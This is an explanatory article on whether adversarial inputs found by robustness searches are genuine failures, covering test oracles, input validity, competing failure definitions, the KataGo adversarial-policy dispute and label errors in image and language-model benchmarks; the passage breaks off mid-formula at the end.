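# Is an adversarial input a genuine failure? Test oracles and input validity in robustness evaluation

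## How a search can report a failure that is not one

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Researchers who measure a system's robustness usually generate these inputs with a program that takes an example with a known label, called the seed, and changes it repeatedly until the system's answer changes. A reported failure is an input that the program counts as a failure, before anyone has checked it.

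Some reported failures are false because the search has changed what the image shows. If it turns a picture of a 5 into a picture of a 1, a network that answers "1" is correct. Such false failures can distort a study's main result. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on altered images that had fooled their best network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. From this small check, the researchers estimated that human performance would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels.

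### From one seed to a reported failure

One example is a neural network that reads house numbers. The Street View House Numbers dataset holds about 600,000 colour images of single digits, each 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel. The network therefore receives each image as an array of 3,072 numbers. It computes a score for each of the ten digits and predicts the digit with the highest score. In this example, the seed is a photograph of a 5 that is labelled 5 and that the network reads correctly.

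A gradient search uses the network's own parameters. It starts from the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with parameters θ gives less probability to the label y on the image x. The gradient of the loss shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe a one-step version,

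x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

which moves every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction, and a stronger version that repeats a smaller step α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The symbol Π means that after each step, the search moves any value that is too far from the seed back to the nearest permitted value. The search reports a failure when a digit other than 5 has the highest score. For five test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that further restarts would rarely find a much higher loss.

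Evolutionary search does not need gradients. It keeps a population of altered copies, scores each by how close the network is to changing its prediction, discards the poor ones and mutates the rest. The mutations need not change pixels directly. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compare several tools that differ on this point. Sinvad adds a random number to one element of a latent vector, a short numerical code that a generative network turns into a picture. DeepJanus represents a digit as a vector drawing and shifts the parameters that control its strokes.

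In ordinary software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program random input until something breaks. Fuzzing for neural networks is more selective. DLFuzz, for example, adds noise to the seed's pixels and favours noise that makes a misclassification more likely. Newer tools mix these ideas. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) encode the seed, move its code one step towards the code of an image from another class, and decode the result.

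Most attacks in robustness research also have a perturbation budget, the largest change to the seed that the search may make. This change is most commonly measured by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value in the array. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the search move each value up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 100, for example, may end anywhere from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses both limits.

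The limit applies to each value separately, so the total change can be considerable. If all 3,072 colour values, scaled from 0 to 1, move by the full 8/255, the new image lies about 1.74 from the seed in straight-line distance. Croce and colleagues allow 0.5 when they set a budget in straight-line distance instead.

Croce and colleagues take their limits on image changes, such as 8/255, from earlier literature. These limits were chosen so that the true label "should stay the same" when an ordinary image is changed within them, but the search does not test that assumption. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 "unrealistically strong", but its objection is that simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, not that their true labels change. Software-testing tools can be less strict. The pixel-changing tools that Riccio and Tonella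 examined either had no limit or limited only each individual change, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

Robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of test examples that the system still classifies correctly after the search has tried to make it fail. Researchers treat it as an upper bound on the system's real robustness, since a better search might have found more failures. That reasoning works only if the failures already found are genuine. False failures lower the figure, and enough of them push it below the system's real robustness.

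### Who decides that the answer is wrong

To count failures, a search needs a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The paper traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct behaviour for a given input. Elaine Weyuker gave the problem its classic form in 1982, when she wrote about "non-testable" programs. People write these programs to obtain an answer they do not have, so they have nothing to compare the output with. Testing a classifier on an unlabelled image poses much the same problem, and a search produces many such images.

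Barr and colleagues sort the responses to the problem into four groups:

- A specified oracle checks the output against a formal statement of what the program should do. For a program that squares its input i, the output must equal i².
- A derived oracle takes its information from some other source, such as an earlier version of the program, a second program that another team wrote independently, or a metamorphic relation, which is a rule saying how the output should behave when the input changes in a stated way.
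- An implicit oracle relies on facts that hold for nearly all programs. A crash is almost always a fault, whatever the program was for.
- A human oracle is a person who looks at the output and judges it. Research in this group tries to reduce the labour.

One survey classified 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones and 76 with implicit ones. Only 56 dealt with cases where no automated oracle exists.

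Nobody can write down a formula for which arrays of 3,072 numbers show a 5, so a specified oracle isn't feasible for an image classifier. People can judge the images, but they are slow, and a search may try thousands. Most searches therefore use a derived oracle. They copy the seed's label as the reference label, assume that the alteration was label-preserving (that the seed's correct label is still correct afterwards), and count any output that differs from the reference label as a failure.

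Some searches do not use a label. Duan and colleagues count an altered image as "fault-revealing" if the network's prediction differs from its own prediction on the seed or, in another setting, if two networks give different predictions for the image. They interpret a changed prediction only as a sign of instability, not as a definitive error. This caution is sensible because, under the changed-prediction rule, a network that misclassifies the seed but classifies the altered image correctly counts as failing, unless the tester has removed the misclassified seeds beforehand.

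Barr and colleagues define these mistakes by comparing a real oracle with an imagined "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle that rejects a correct "1" because the seed's label was 5 is incomplete. They note that, in general, no test oracle can be both sound and complete, so we should expect some error, and it makes sense to ask how much.

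### What makes an input valid

With ordinary programs, testers can often tell whether an input is valid before they look at any output. For example, a function that computes square roots of positive numbers has a precondition, a condition that its input must meet, and it can raise an exception when a test passes it −4. The exception shows that the test input was invalid, so it doesn't count as a failure of the function.

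A neural network has no such check on meaning and accepts any array of the right shape. As Riccio and Tonella point out, a classifier of animal pictures that receives a photograph of a car will return the name of an animal without raising an exception. This also rules out the automated oracle that takes the least effort, which is to check whether the program crashes. Fuzzing works well on ordinary software because the program must not crash on any input, however meaningless, whereas a network can be required to answer correctly only on inputs that have a correct answer.

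An explicit precondition can make it easier to generate valid test inputs. Functions in deep-learning libraries, unlike trained networks, contain code that checks their inputs. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) used these checks to produce examples of valid and invalid inputs, then trained models to tell the two apart. This raised the pass rate of an existing input generator from 29.1% to 60.7%. House numbers have no built-in check from which a model could learn.

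Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input for a deep-learning system as one to which "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The label has to come from the task, so the car is invalid for the animal classifier however sharp the photograph. "Confidently" excludes a smudge halfway between 5 and 6 whose label a person could only guess. The input does not have to be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look unlike any real dog and still be recognisable as an animal. A drawback of this definition is that validity depends on which people one asks and how one asks them.

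### Four verdicts

Once a search has reported a failure, there are four things it may have found.

A search can report a false failure if the seed's label is wrong. Suppose an annotator labeled a photograph of a 6 as a 5, and the network also classifies it as a 5. The search treats the image as a correctly classified seed. It then adds a little noise, and the network's prediction changes to 6. The new prediction is correct, but the search reports a failure because it doesn't match the label. The noise was small and the image still shows a 6, so limiting the size of the change would not have prevented the error.

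The altered image may be invalid. DeepXplore, another of the tools that Riccio and Tonella studied, has a "light" operation that brightens or darkens the whole image. It turned some seeds almost completely white or black, and people could no longer recognise anything in them. Such an image has no correct digit label, so the network's output for it is not evidence of how well the network reads digits. Rejecting such images might be a useful requirement, but it is a separate one that the search was not testing.

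A search can produce a valid image whose correct label differs from the seed's. Sinvad started from a house number 5 and produced a realistic house number that people read as a 1. If the network answers "1", it is right and the reference label is wrong. If it answers "7", the failure is genuine, even though the search detected it by comparing the answer with the outdated label 5. The search's verdict is also unreliable when the seed itself was mislabelled, though it may still be correct.

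A reported failure can also be genuine, meaning that the input is valid and the output is wrong. In one clear case, DLFuzz adds faint grey noise to the black background of a handwritten 5. People still see a 5, but the network outputs a different digit.

Discarding every off-distribution image (one unlike the training data) would shorten the work, but it would also remove some valid inputs and keep some invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella give examples of both. DeepJanus redrew colour photographs of house numbers as plain black-and-white digits. The training set contained nothing like them, and automated checks that compare an input with the training data rejected almost all of them, yet people could still read many of the numbers. Sinvad, working on ImageNet, produced patchworks of texture and colour in which people saw no real-world object. The same checks accepted them because every small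 patch resembled something in the training photographs.

### Measuring a check

Any procedure for separating genuine failures from false ones will itself make errors, and two numbers describe them. Precision is the share of the failures the check keeps that are genuine. Recall is the share of all genuine failures that the check keeps. Suppose people have carefully judged 200 reported failures and found 100 genuine and 100 false, and that an automated check then sorts the same 200 (the counts are invented):

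| | Genuine failures | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Check keeps | 90 | 30 |
| Check discards | 10 | 70 |

The check keeps 120 failures, of which 90 are genuine, so its precision is 90/120, or 75%. It keeps 90 of the 100 genuine failures, so its recall is 90%. Low precision makes the system look worse than it is and leads engineers to spend time on defects that do not exist, while low recall hides real defects. Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone must also review the discarded failures.

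Precision depends on the mix of genuine and false failures as well as on the check. If a batch has 20 genuine failures and 180 false ones, the same check, at the same error rates, keeps 18 genuine failures and 54 false ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 25%. A precision figure from one search tool may therefore be a poor estimate for another tool that produces a larger share of false failures.

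Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of the check's verdicts that are correct. In this last batch, the check correctly classifies 18 genuine and 126 false failures, so its accuracy is 72%. A check that discarded every reported failure would be 90% accurate on the same batch, although it would find no defects.

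## Writing down what counts as a failure

Testers can't compute a check's precision or recall until they have decided which reported failures are genuine. That decision depends on what the test is for, which inputs the system has to handle, and what the right answer is for each of them. Testers should settle these points before running the search, because afterwards it is too easy to call an embarrassing failure invalid or to keep an impressive one that they would have rejected under stricter criteria.

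### Three definitions of a failure

Researchers do not all mean the same thing when they say that an altered input fools a model. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use into three. In their notation, x is the seed, x′ is the altered input, h(x) is the model's prediction for x, and c(x) is the true label of x. Each definition compares h(x′), the model's answer on the altered input, with something else:

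- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer differs from the model's own answer on the seed.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the seed's true label. The name reflects the idea that x′ is a damaged copy of x, from which the model should recover the original label.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the true label of the altered input itself. The error region is the set of all inputs on which the model is wrong.

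A model that takes a single number x as input can show the differences. Let the true label be 1 when x is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Let the model predict 1 only when x is above 0.2. The model is wrong when x is above 0 and up to 0.2, and right everywhere else.

| Move | Model's answer | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to −0.05 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | failure | failure | no failure |
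| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 1 | failure | no failure | no failure |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 | failure | failure | failure |
| −0.05 to 0.1 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 | no failure | no failure | failure |

In the move from 0.5 to −0.05, the true label changes and the model's answer correctly changes with it, as with the house number 5 that a search turns into a 1. In the move from 0.1 to 0.3, the model starts out wrong and ends up right. The move from −0.05 to 0.1 is a failure, but most searches would never report it because the model's answer matches the seed's label. This happens when a search redraws a 5 as a 1 and the network still answers "5".

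The choice of definition also changes the summary figures. Diochnos and colleagues define the error-region risk as the probability that a randomly drawn seed has at least one such failure within reach,

Riskᵣ(h, c) = Pr[some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)],

where r is the perturbation budget. Suppose that the seeds lie evenly between −1 and 1 and that the search may move each one by up to 0.1. Every seed between −0.1 and 0.3 can reach the stretch where the model is wrong, so the risk is 20%. With the corrupted-instance condition in the formula the figure is 15%, and with prediction change it is 10%. Now correct the model's threshold to 0, so that it never errs. The error-region risk falls to zero, but the other two definitions still give 10%.

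If no permitted change alters the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. The prediction-change definition agrees with them only if the model also classifies every seed correctly. Researchers usually allow only small changes to images to try to keep the true label the same.

Prediction change can also make a model look much safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules that read a string of random bits and answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. In an invented example, the true rule lists 2 bits and the learned rule lists those 2 plus 18 others. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 3 on average to make it wrong. The attacker only has to set the 2 bits on the true rule's list to 1. The true answer is then "yes", but the learned rule almost always still answers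 "no".

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition and treat the other two as possible approximations when c(x′) is unknown. Here, a genuine failure means an error-region failure on a valid input. However, robust accuracy normally relies on the corrupted-instance definition, with the recorded label used in place of c(x), and Duan and colleagues use prediction change. A specification should therefore name both the failure the tester cares about and the substitute the program will count.

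### Security tests and reliability tests

Whether an error on a bizarre input matters depends on the purpose of the test. A security test is meant to find harm an attacker could cause, so it counts errors on any input the attacker can submit, however odd. A reliability test counts only errors on inputs that can occur in ordinary use.

"Any input that the attacker can submit" still needs a more precise definition, because attackers work under different limits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish five sets of rules and look for a real situation that fits each.

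| Rule set | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given seed, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given seed, with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
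| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam images; malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone by face recognition |

Viewers of the pirated boxing match will tolerate cropping or an added border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. Yet in most of the research that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, well over fifty papers, the rules come closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, where the attacker receives a randomly chosen seed input and may alter it only slightly. Papers often justified these rules with the example of an attacker who subtly changes a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

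They also suggest a simple test of any proposed rules, which they call the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs in the hope that the system will get one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. A security specification limited to altered seeds does not cover this attack.

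A reliability test should consider how often an input occurs as well as whether it can occur. Wind blows stop signs over, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so the designers of a self-driving car have to plan for both. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one, and made fewer mistakes overall only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

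The purpose can also change which inputs are valid. Gilmer and colleagues describe experiments with sounds that people could not understand but that voice-controlled devices interpreted as commands. Such a sound is an invalid test of transcription, because no listener could say what the correct transcript is. But a voice assistant that unlocks the door when the sound is played has failed, because the correct response to unintelligible noise is to do nothing. The same applies to any system that can refuse an input. If the house-number reader had an eleventh answer, "no digit", an almost white image would have a correct label too.

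### Valid, realistic and imperceptible

People often confuse validity with two other properties, realism and imperceptibility. An input is realistic if it could occur in use, or at least looks as though it could. An alteration is imperceptible if a person cannot tell the new input from the seed. Of the three properties, only imperceptibility requires a comparison with the seed.

An input can remain valid even when the change to it is visible. Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits. In one, they altered only background pixels at least a short distance from the strokes. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read. In the other, they drew a straight line at a random angle across the image, and it took a median of six attempts to produce an error. Both attacks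 exceeded the budget used in training, so the results do not contradict the network's reported robustness. But the errors count as failures under any specification that requires only that the content be preserved.

The images with altered backgrounds lay so far from their seeds that a budget large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. Numerical distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most photographs it is a large change by the usual measures.

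A realistic input can still be invalid. A real photograph of a house number may be too blurred for anyone to read, and adding imperceptible noise to it gives another unreadable photograph. An imperceptible change does not affect whether an input is valid, so the result is valid only if the seed was.

A specification should state whether it requires validity, realism or imperceptibility, and why. A tester can call an output wrong only if the input is valid. Realism matters for reliability tests, and for security tests in which a person is watching. Imperceptibility is harder to justify as a requirement, because Gilmer and colleagues found no real attack that depended on it. It is still a convenient way to be fairly sure that the label has not changed.

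### Rules for a contest without seeds

An evaluation can avoid relying on a seed's label by not using seeds. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public contest that works this way. Defenders submit a model that must answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive the model's code and may submit any image. An attack succeeds if human judges agree that the image shows one of the two objects and the model names the other. The contest applies the error-region definition, with the judges supplying c(x′).

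Money depended on the verdicts, so the proposal had to define exactly which images were eligible. At least three people judge each image, and it is eligible only if every judge is sure that one object is present and the other is absent, and is confident that no other judge would disagree. The object must fill at least half of the image, lie wholly inside the frame and have nothing in front of it. Paintings, toys and sculptures are ineligible, but photorealistic computer renderings are allowed.

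The rules also prevent a defender from avoiding mistakes by always abstaining. A defence must answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, and answer all of those correctly. It may abstain on anything else. A single confident error breaks it, and the first defence that remains unbroken for 90 days wins the main prize.

These conditions exclude many inputs that Riccio and Tonella would accept as valid. A bird half hidden by a branch is still recognisably a bird, and a model that calls it a bicycle is wrong. In the terms of the previous section, Brown and colleagues chose precision over recall, accepting this loss to get verdicts that few people would dispute. A review board partly makes up for it. Defenders can appeal if they find an accepted image ambiguous, and attackers can appeal in exceptional cases. Before awarding the main prize, the board must also examine all the images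 the judges rejected and confirm that they were invalid.

### The KataGo dispute

Even in Go, where players normally know which moves are legal and who has won, researchers need such rules, as a dispute over the program KataGo showed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, so every input it gave KataGo was a legal position.

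Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, which means it didn't look ahead before each move. In that mode KataGo was about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary secured a small corner of the board, left KataGo the rest, and scattered weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, the adversary scored its corner, but KataGo scored nothing for its area because enemy stones were still in it.

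Critics on Go forums called this a win on a technicality. Human players who reach such a position agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under that practice, KataGo would have won easily. The researchers partly conceded the point on their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, writing that KataGo's confidence in its position was "in a way" right because it could have captured most of those stones without difficulty.

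Some critics also suggested that KataGo had passed early because its developers had built it to play politely against people, or that it was playing under rules unlike those of its training. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features for human-style play, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* makes the same point. KataGo had trained under several sets of rules and receives the current set as part of its input. The rules in the experiment were at least as common in its training as any other set. They do remove some dead stones automatically, but only from areas that their owner could not lose even by passing on every turn.

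The two sides disagreed about c(x′), the correct result, though they agreed about every move. Under the rules given to KataGo as input, passing lost the game when a winning move was available, so the failure is genuine. If the specification had been to play well against people under human conventions, the same game would have been a false failure. The critics' objection is strongest as a claim about importance, because the weakness mattered little to people who practiced against KataGo and largely disappeared once the program searched more than a few moves.

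Wang and colleagues then removed the disputed behaviour by changing KataGo's code so that it could not pass while passing could still affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it learned a strategy that has nothing to do with passing or scoring. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

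This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, a level the researchers judge to be well beyond the best human players, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program, so the patch had not created the weakness. At ten million visits, when a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of games, though only 50 were played.

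Human amateurs beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo must come from a particular weakness in KataGo rather than from greater overall skill. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Later work suggests that the weakness is also hard to remove. KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon won almost no games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of that defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table gives the win rates of adversaries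 trained further against each defended program.

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 network (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of mutual training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues avoided a second dispute over definitions by writing down their own. They call a Go program "human robust" if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. None of the defended programs met this standard.

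Another of their attacks does depend on a rule, Go's ban on repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones that the rule kept it from profitably winning back. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks every move the rule forbids. Giving the stones away would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. So an exploit that relies on a rule can still expose a genuine failure, provided the rule is part of the specification.

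### What the specification must contain

The items below would have settled most of these disagreements in advance. The examples are for the house-number reader.

- The purpose. A reliability test might estimate how often the reader errs on photographs from a mapping car. A security test should say who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, and whether a person will see the input.
- The system as tested. This covers the version of the network, its settings, the amount of computation it may use, any rules it receives as input, and whether it may abstain.
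- The valid inputs. For instance, "a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels in which a competent reader sees one main digit". For tables and programs, testers can often write this item as formal constraints. The specification should also give the required response to everything else, or state that the test ignores such inputs.
- The correct answer. Someone has to decide the true label of the altered image, and the specification should say who, how many of them must agree, and what happens when they do not.
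- The permitted changes. These include where the seeds come from, which alterations the search may make, and the perturbation budget, if there is one, with the reason for its size. A security test also needs limits on what the attacker knows about the system and how many attempts are allowed.
- The substitute that the search will count. If the program compares outputs with the seed's label, the specification should say so and describe how testers will later check that the label still applies.
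- The result. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, one failure was decisive. A test that reports a rate must also define the denominator, including whether seeds that the network already misreads belong in it.

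## Checking the labels of the starting examples

Because most searches reuse the seed's label as the reference label, one labelling error can affect every verdict that follows.

In the earlier example, an image of a 6 was labelled as a 5, and the network also answered "5". The search reported a false failure when the answer changed to "6". If the answer had stayed at "5", the program would have counted a real misreading as evidence of robustness. If the network had answered "6" from the start, the program would have counted a failure before the search changed anything.

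### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A program compared each label with a trained network's predictions and flagged the suspicious ones. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example and chose the given label, the network's predicted label, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label.

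| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged by the program | 100 | 275 | 5,440 |
| Errors after human review | 15 (0.15%) | 54 (0.54%) | 2,916 (5.83%) |
| of which: the alternative is right | 10 | 18 | 1,428 |
| of which: both are right | – | 0 | 597 |
| of which: neither is right | 3 | 4 | 293 |
| of which: no majority | 2 | 32 | 598 |

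The program's precision was therefore 15% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54% on ImageNet. The workers reached no majority on more than half of the CIFAR-10 "errors", so those labels are doubtful rather than clearly wrong.

These rates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged images. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed 1,000 images that the program had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of them. That raises the estimate for the whole set to about 20%, so the program had flagged fewer than a third of the problem images. However, in over half of the problem images that the program missed, the given label was right and a second label was right too. If such images are excluded, the experts' percentages imply that roughly 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

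Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) did a more thorough recount in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, training seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images from scratch. They found a slightly higher error rate of about 12%, which includes the 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class. For CIFAR-10, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, puts the rate at 0.8%, using a dataset with about 50 human votes per image.

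### Confident learning, step by step

The flagging program used the method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which finds label errors from a classifier's probabilities. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the individual image. It allows for a leopard being labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but it treats a blurred photo of a leopard as just as likely to be mislabelled as a sharp one.

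Here are eight house numbers with invented probabilities. The other digits share whatever is left over.

| Image | Given label | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 | Estimated label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.97 |
| B | 5 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.94 |
| C | 5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.82 |
| D | 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 6 | −0.64 |
| E | 6 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 6 | 0.75 |
| F | 6 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.50 |
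| G | 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 | none | −0.25 |
| H | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | none | 0.20 |

The probabilities for each image must be out-of-sample, which means they come from a network that did not train on that image. Otherwise the network might have memorised the wrong label. A tester can split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate until every image has a prediction.

Each class then gets a threshold, which is the average probability of that class over the images with its label. For 5 it is (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.90 + 0.16)/4 = 0.75, and for 6 it is 0.60.

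An image's estimated label is the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold, or the most probable such class if there are several. The network gives image D a probability of 0.80 for 6, which is above the threshold of 0.60, so D's estimated label is 6, which contradicts its given label. The network's top answer for image G is 5, which also contradicts the given label. But its probability is only 0.60, and the threshold for 5 is 0.75, the network's average on images labelled 5, so G gets no estimated label.

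Next, the method counts the images by given and estimated label.

| | Estimated 5 | Estimated 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Given 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Given 6 | 0 | 2 |

G and H are missing from the second row, so the method scales up that row's counts to total 4, the number of images labelled 6. One image in eight then has an estimated label that differs from the given one, an estimated error rate of 12.5%.

That rate determines how many images a person reviews, starting with those with the lowest margin. An image's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other class. One-eighth of eight images is one, so a person reviews only D, which has the lowest margin. G has the second lowest.

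The 2019 paper proves that the method finds every error if, among other conditions, no probability is wrong by enough to cross its threshold. Real classifiers do not meet that condition, as the precision figures above show. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning picks out and those people recognise.

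When a network classifies a mislabelled seed "correctly" in a robustness test, it has predicted the same wrong label, and confident learning with a similar network is unlikely to flag that seed. In Guo's experiments, a typical classifier agreed with the wrong label on about half of the mislabelled images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Seeds with several right answers

ImageNet's original annotators confirmed or rejected one proposed label per image. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators re-examined 10,000 images and chose all the labels that applied. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reassessed the validation labels and produced a set called ReaL, in which 14.9% of the images have more than one label. Volkov and colleagues put this share at 33.3%, partly because they at first told annotators to mark every object, however small. The share can be higher still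 in newer test sets. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) gives about 48% for ImageNetV2, a replica of ImageNet's validation set.

Volkov and colleagues give eight labels to one photograph originally labelled "computer mouse", which also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. If a search changes the network's answer from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard", the network is unstable, but its answer is still true. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the specification requires the main object or allows any object in the picture.

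An ambiguous image has only one correct label, but the image doesn't contain enough information to determine which. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input x as truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P(c | x) is the probability that x belongs to c. If an image is mislabelled, the class it was given has probability zero, and if it is invalid, every class has probability zero.

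Even a perfect classifier will often miss the recorded label of an ambiguous image. Weiss and colleagues generated digits that resembled two classes at once, and tested networks whose training data included similar images. The networks' first choice matched the recorded label for only 53% of the digits, but the label was among their top two choices for 98%.

Ambiguous images seem to be rare among MNIST seeds. Researchers took the 300 test images on which a classifier was least certain and picked out the 18 that looked most ambiguous. Only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. A tester who dropped every seed that made the classifier uncertain would therefore lose many legible digits.

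### Recent audits of language-model benchmarks

In 2026, audits of language-model benchmarks found the same kinds of error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam analysis to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Some errors had passed unchanged from older datasets into newer benchmarks, and some questions had no single defensible answer.

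Correcting wrong labels can reverse most of the apparent failures on the affected items. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes an audit of a test in which models identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. Experts reviewed 363 flagged labels and changed 211. On those 211 items, the language model GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. But a panel of models had chosen which labels the experts saw, so the audit could easily have missed wrong labels that matched the models' own answers.

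The number of confirmed errors also depends on how many judges must agree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies, where a person had marked the better reply in each pair. One language model acting as judge confirmed 191 labelling errors. At least two of three judges agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

### How much of a failure count label errors can explain

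Label errors tend to be more common among the images that classifiers get wrong. Guo tested 66 classifiers on ImageNet's unaltered images and found that 61% of the images they all got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. AI coding agents ran these experiments under Guo's direction, but the pattern also held with the older ReaL labels.

If a share e of the test labels is wrong and a network's robust accuracy is R, then wrong labels can account for at most

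e / (1 − R)

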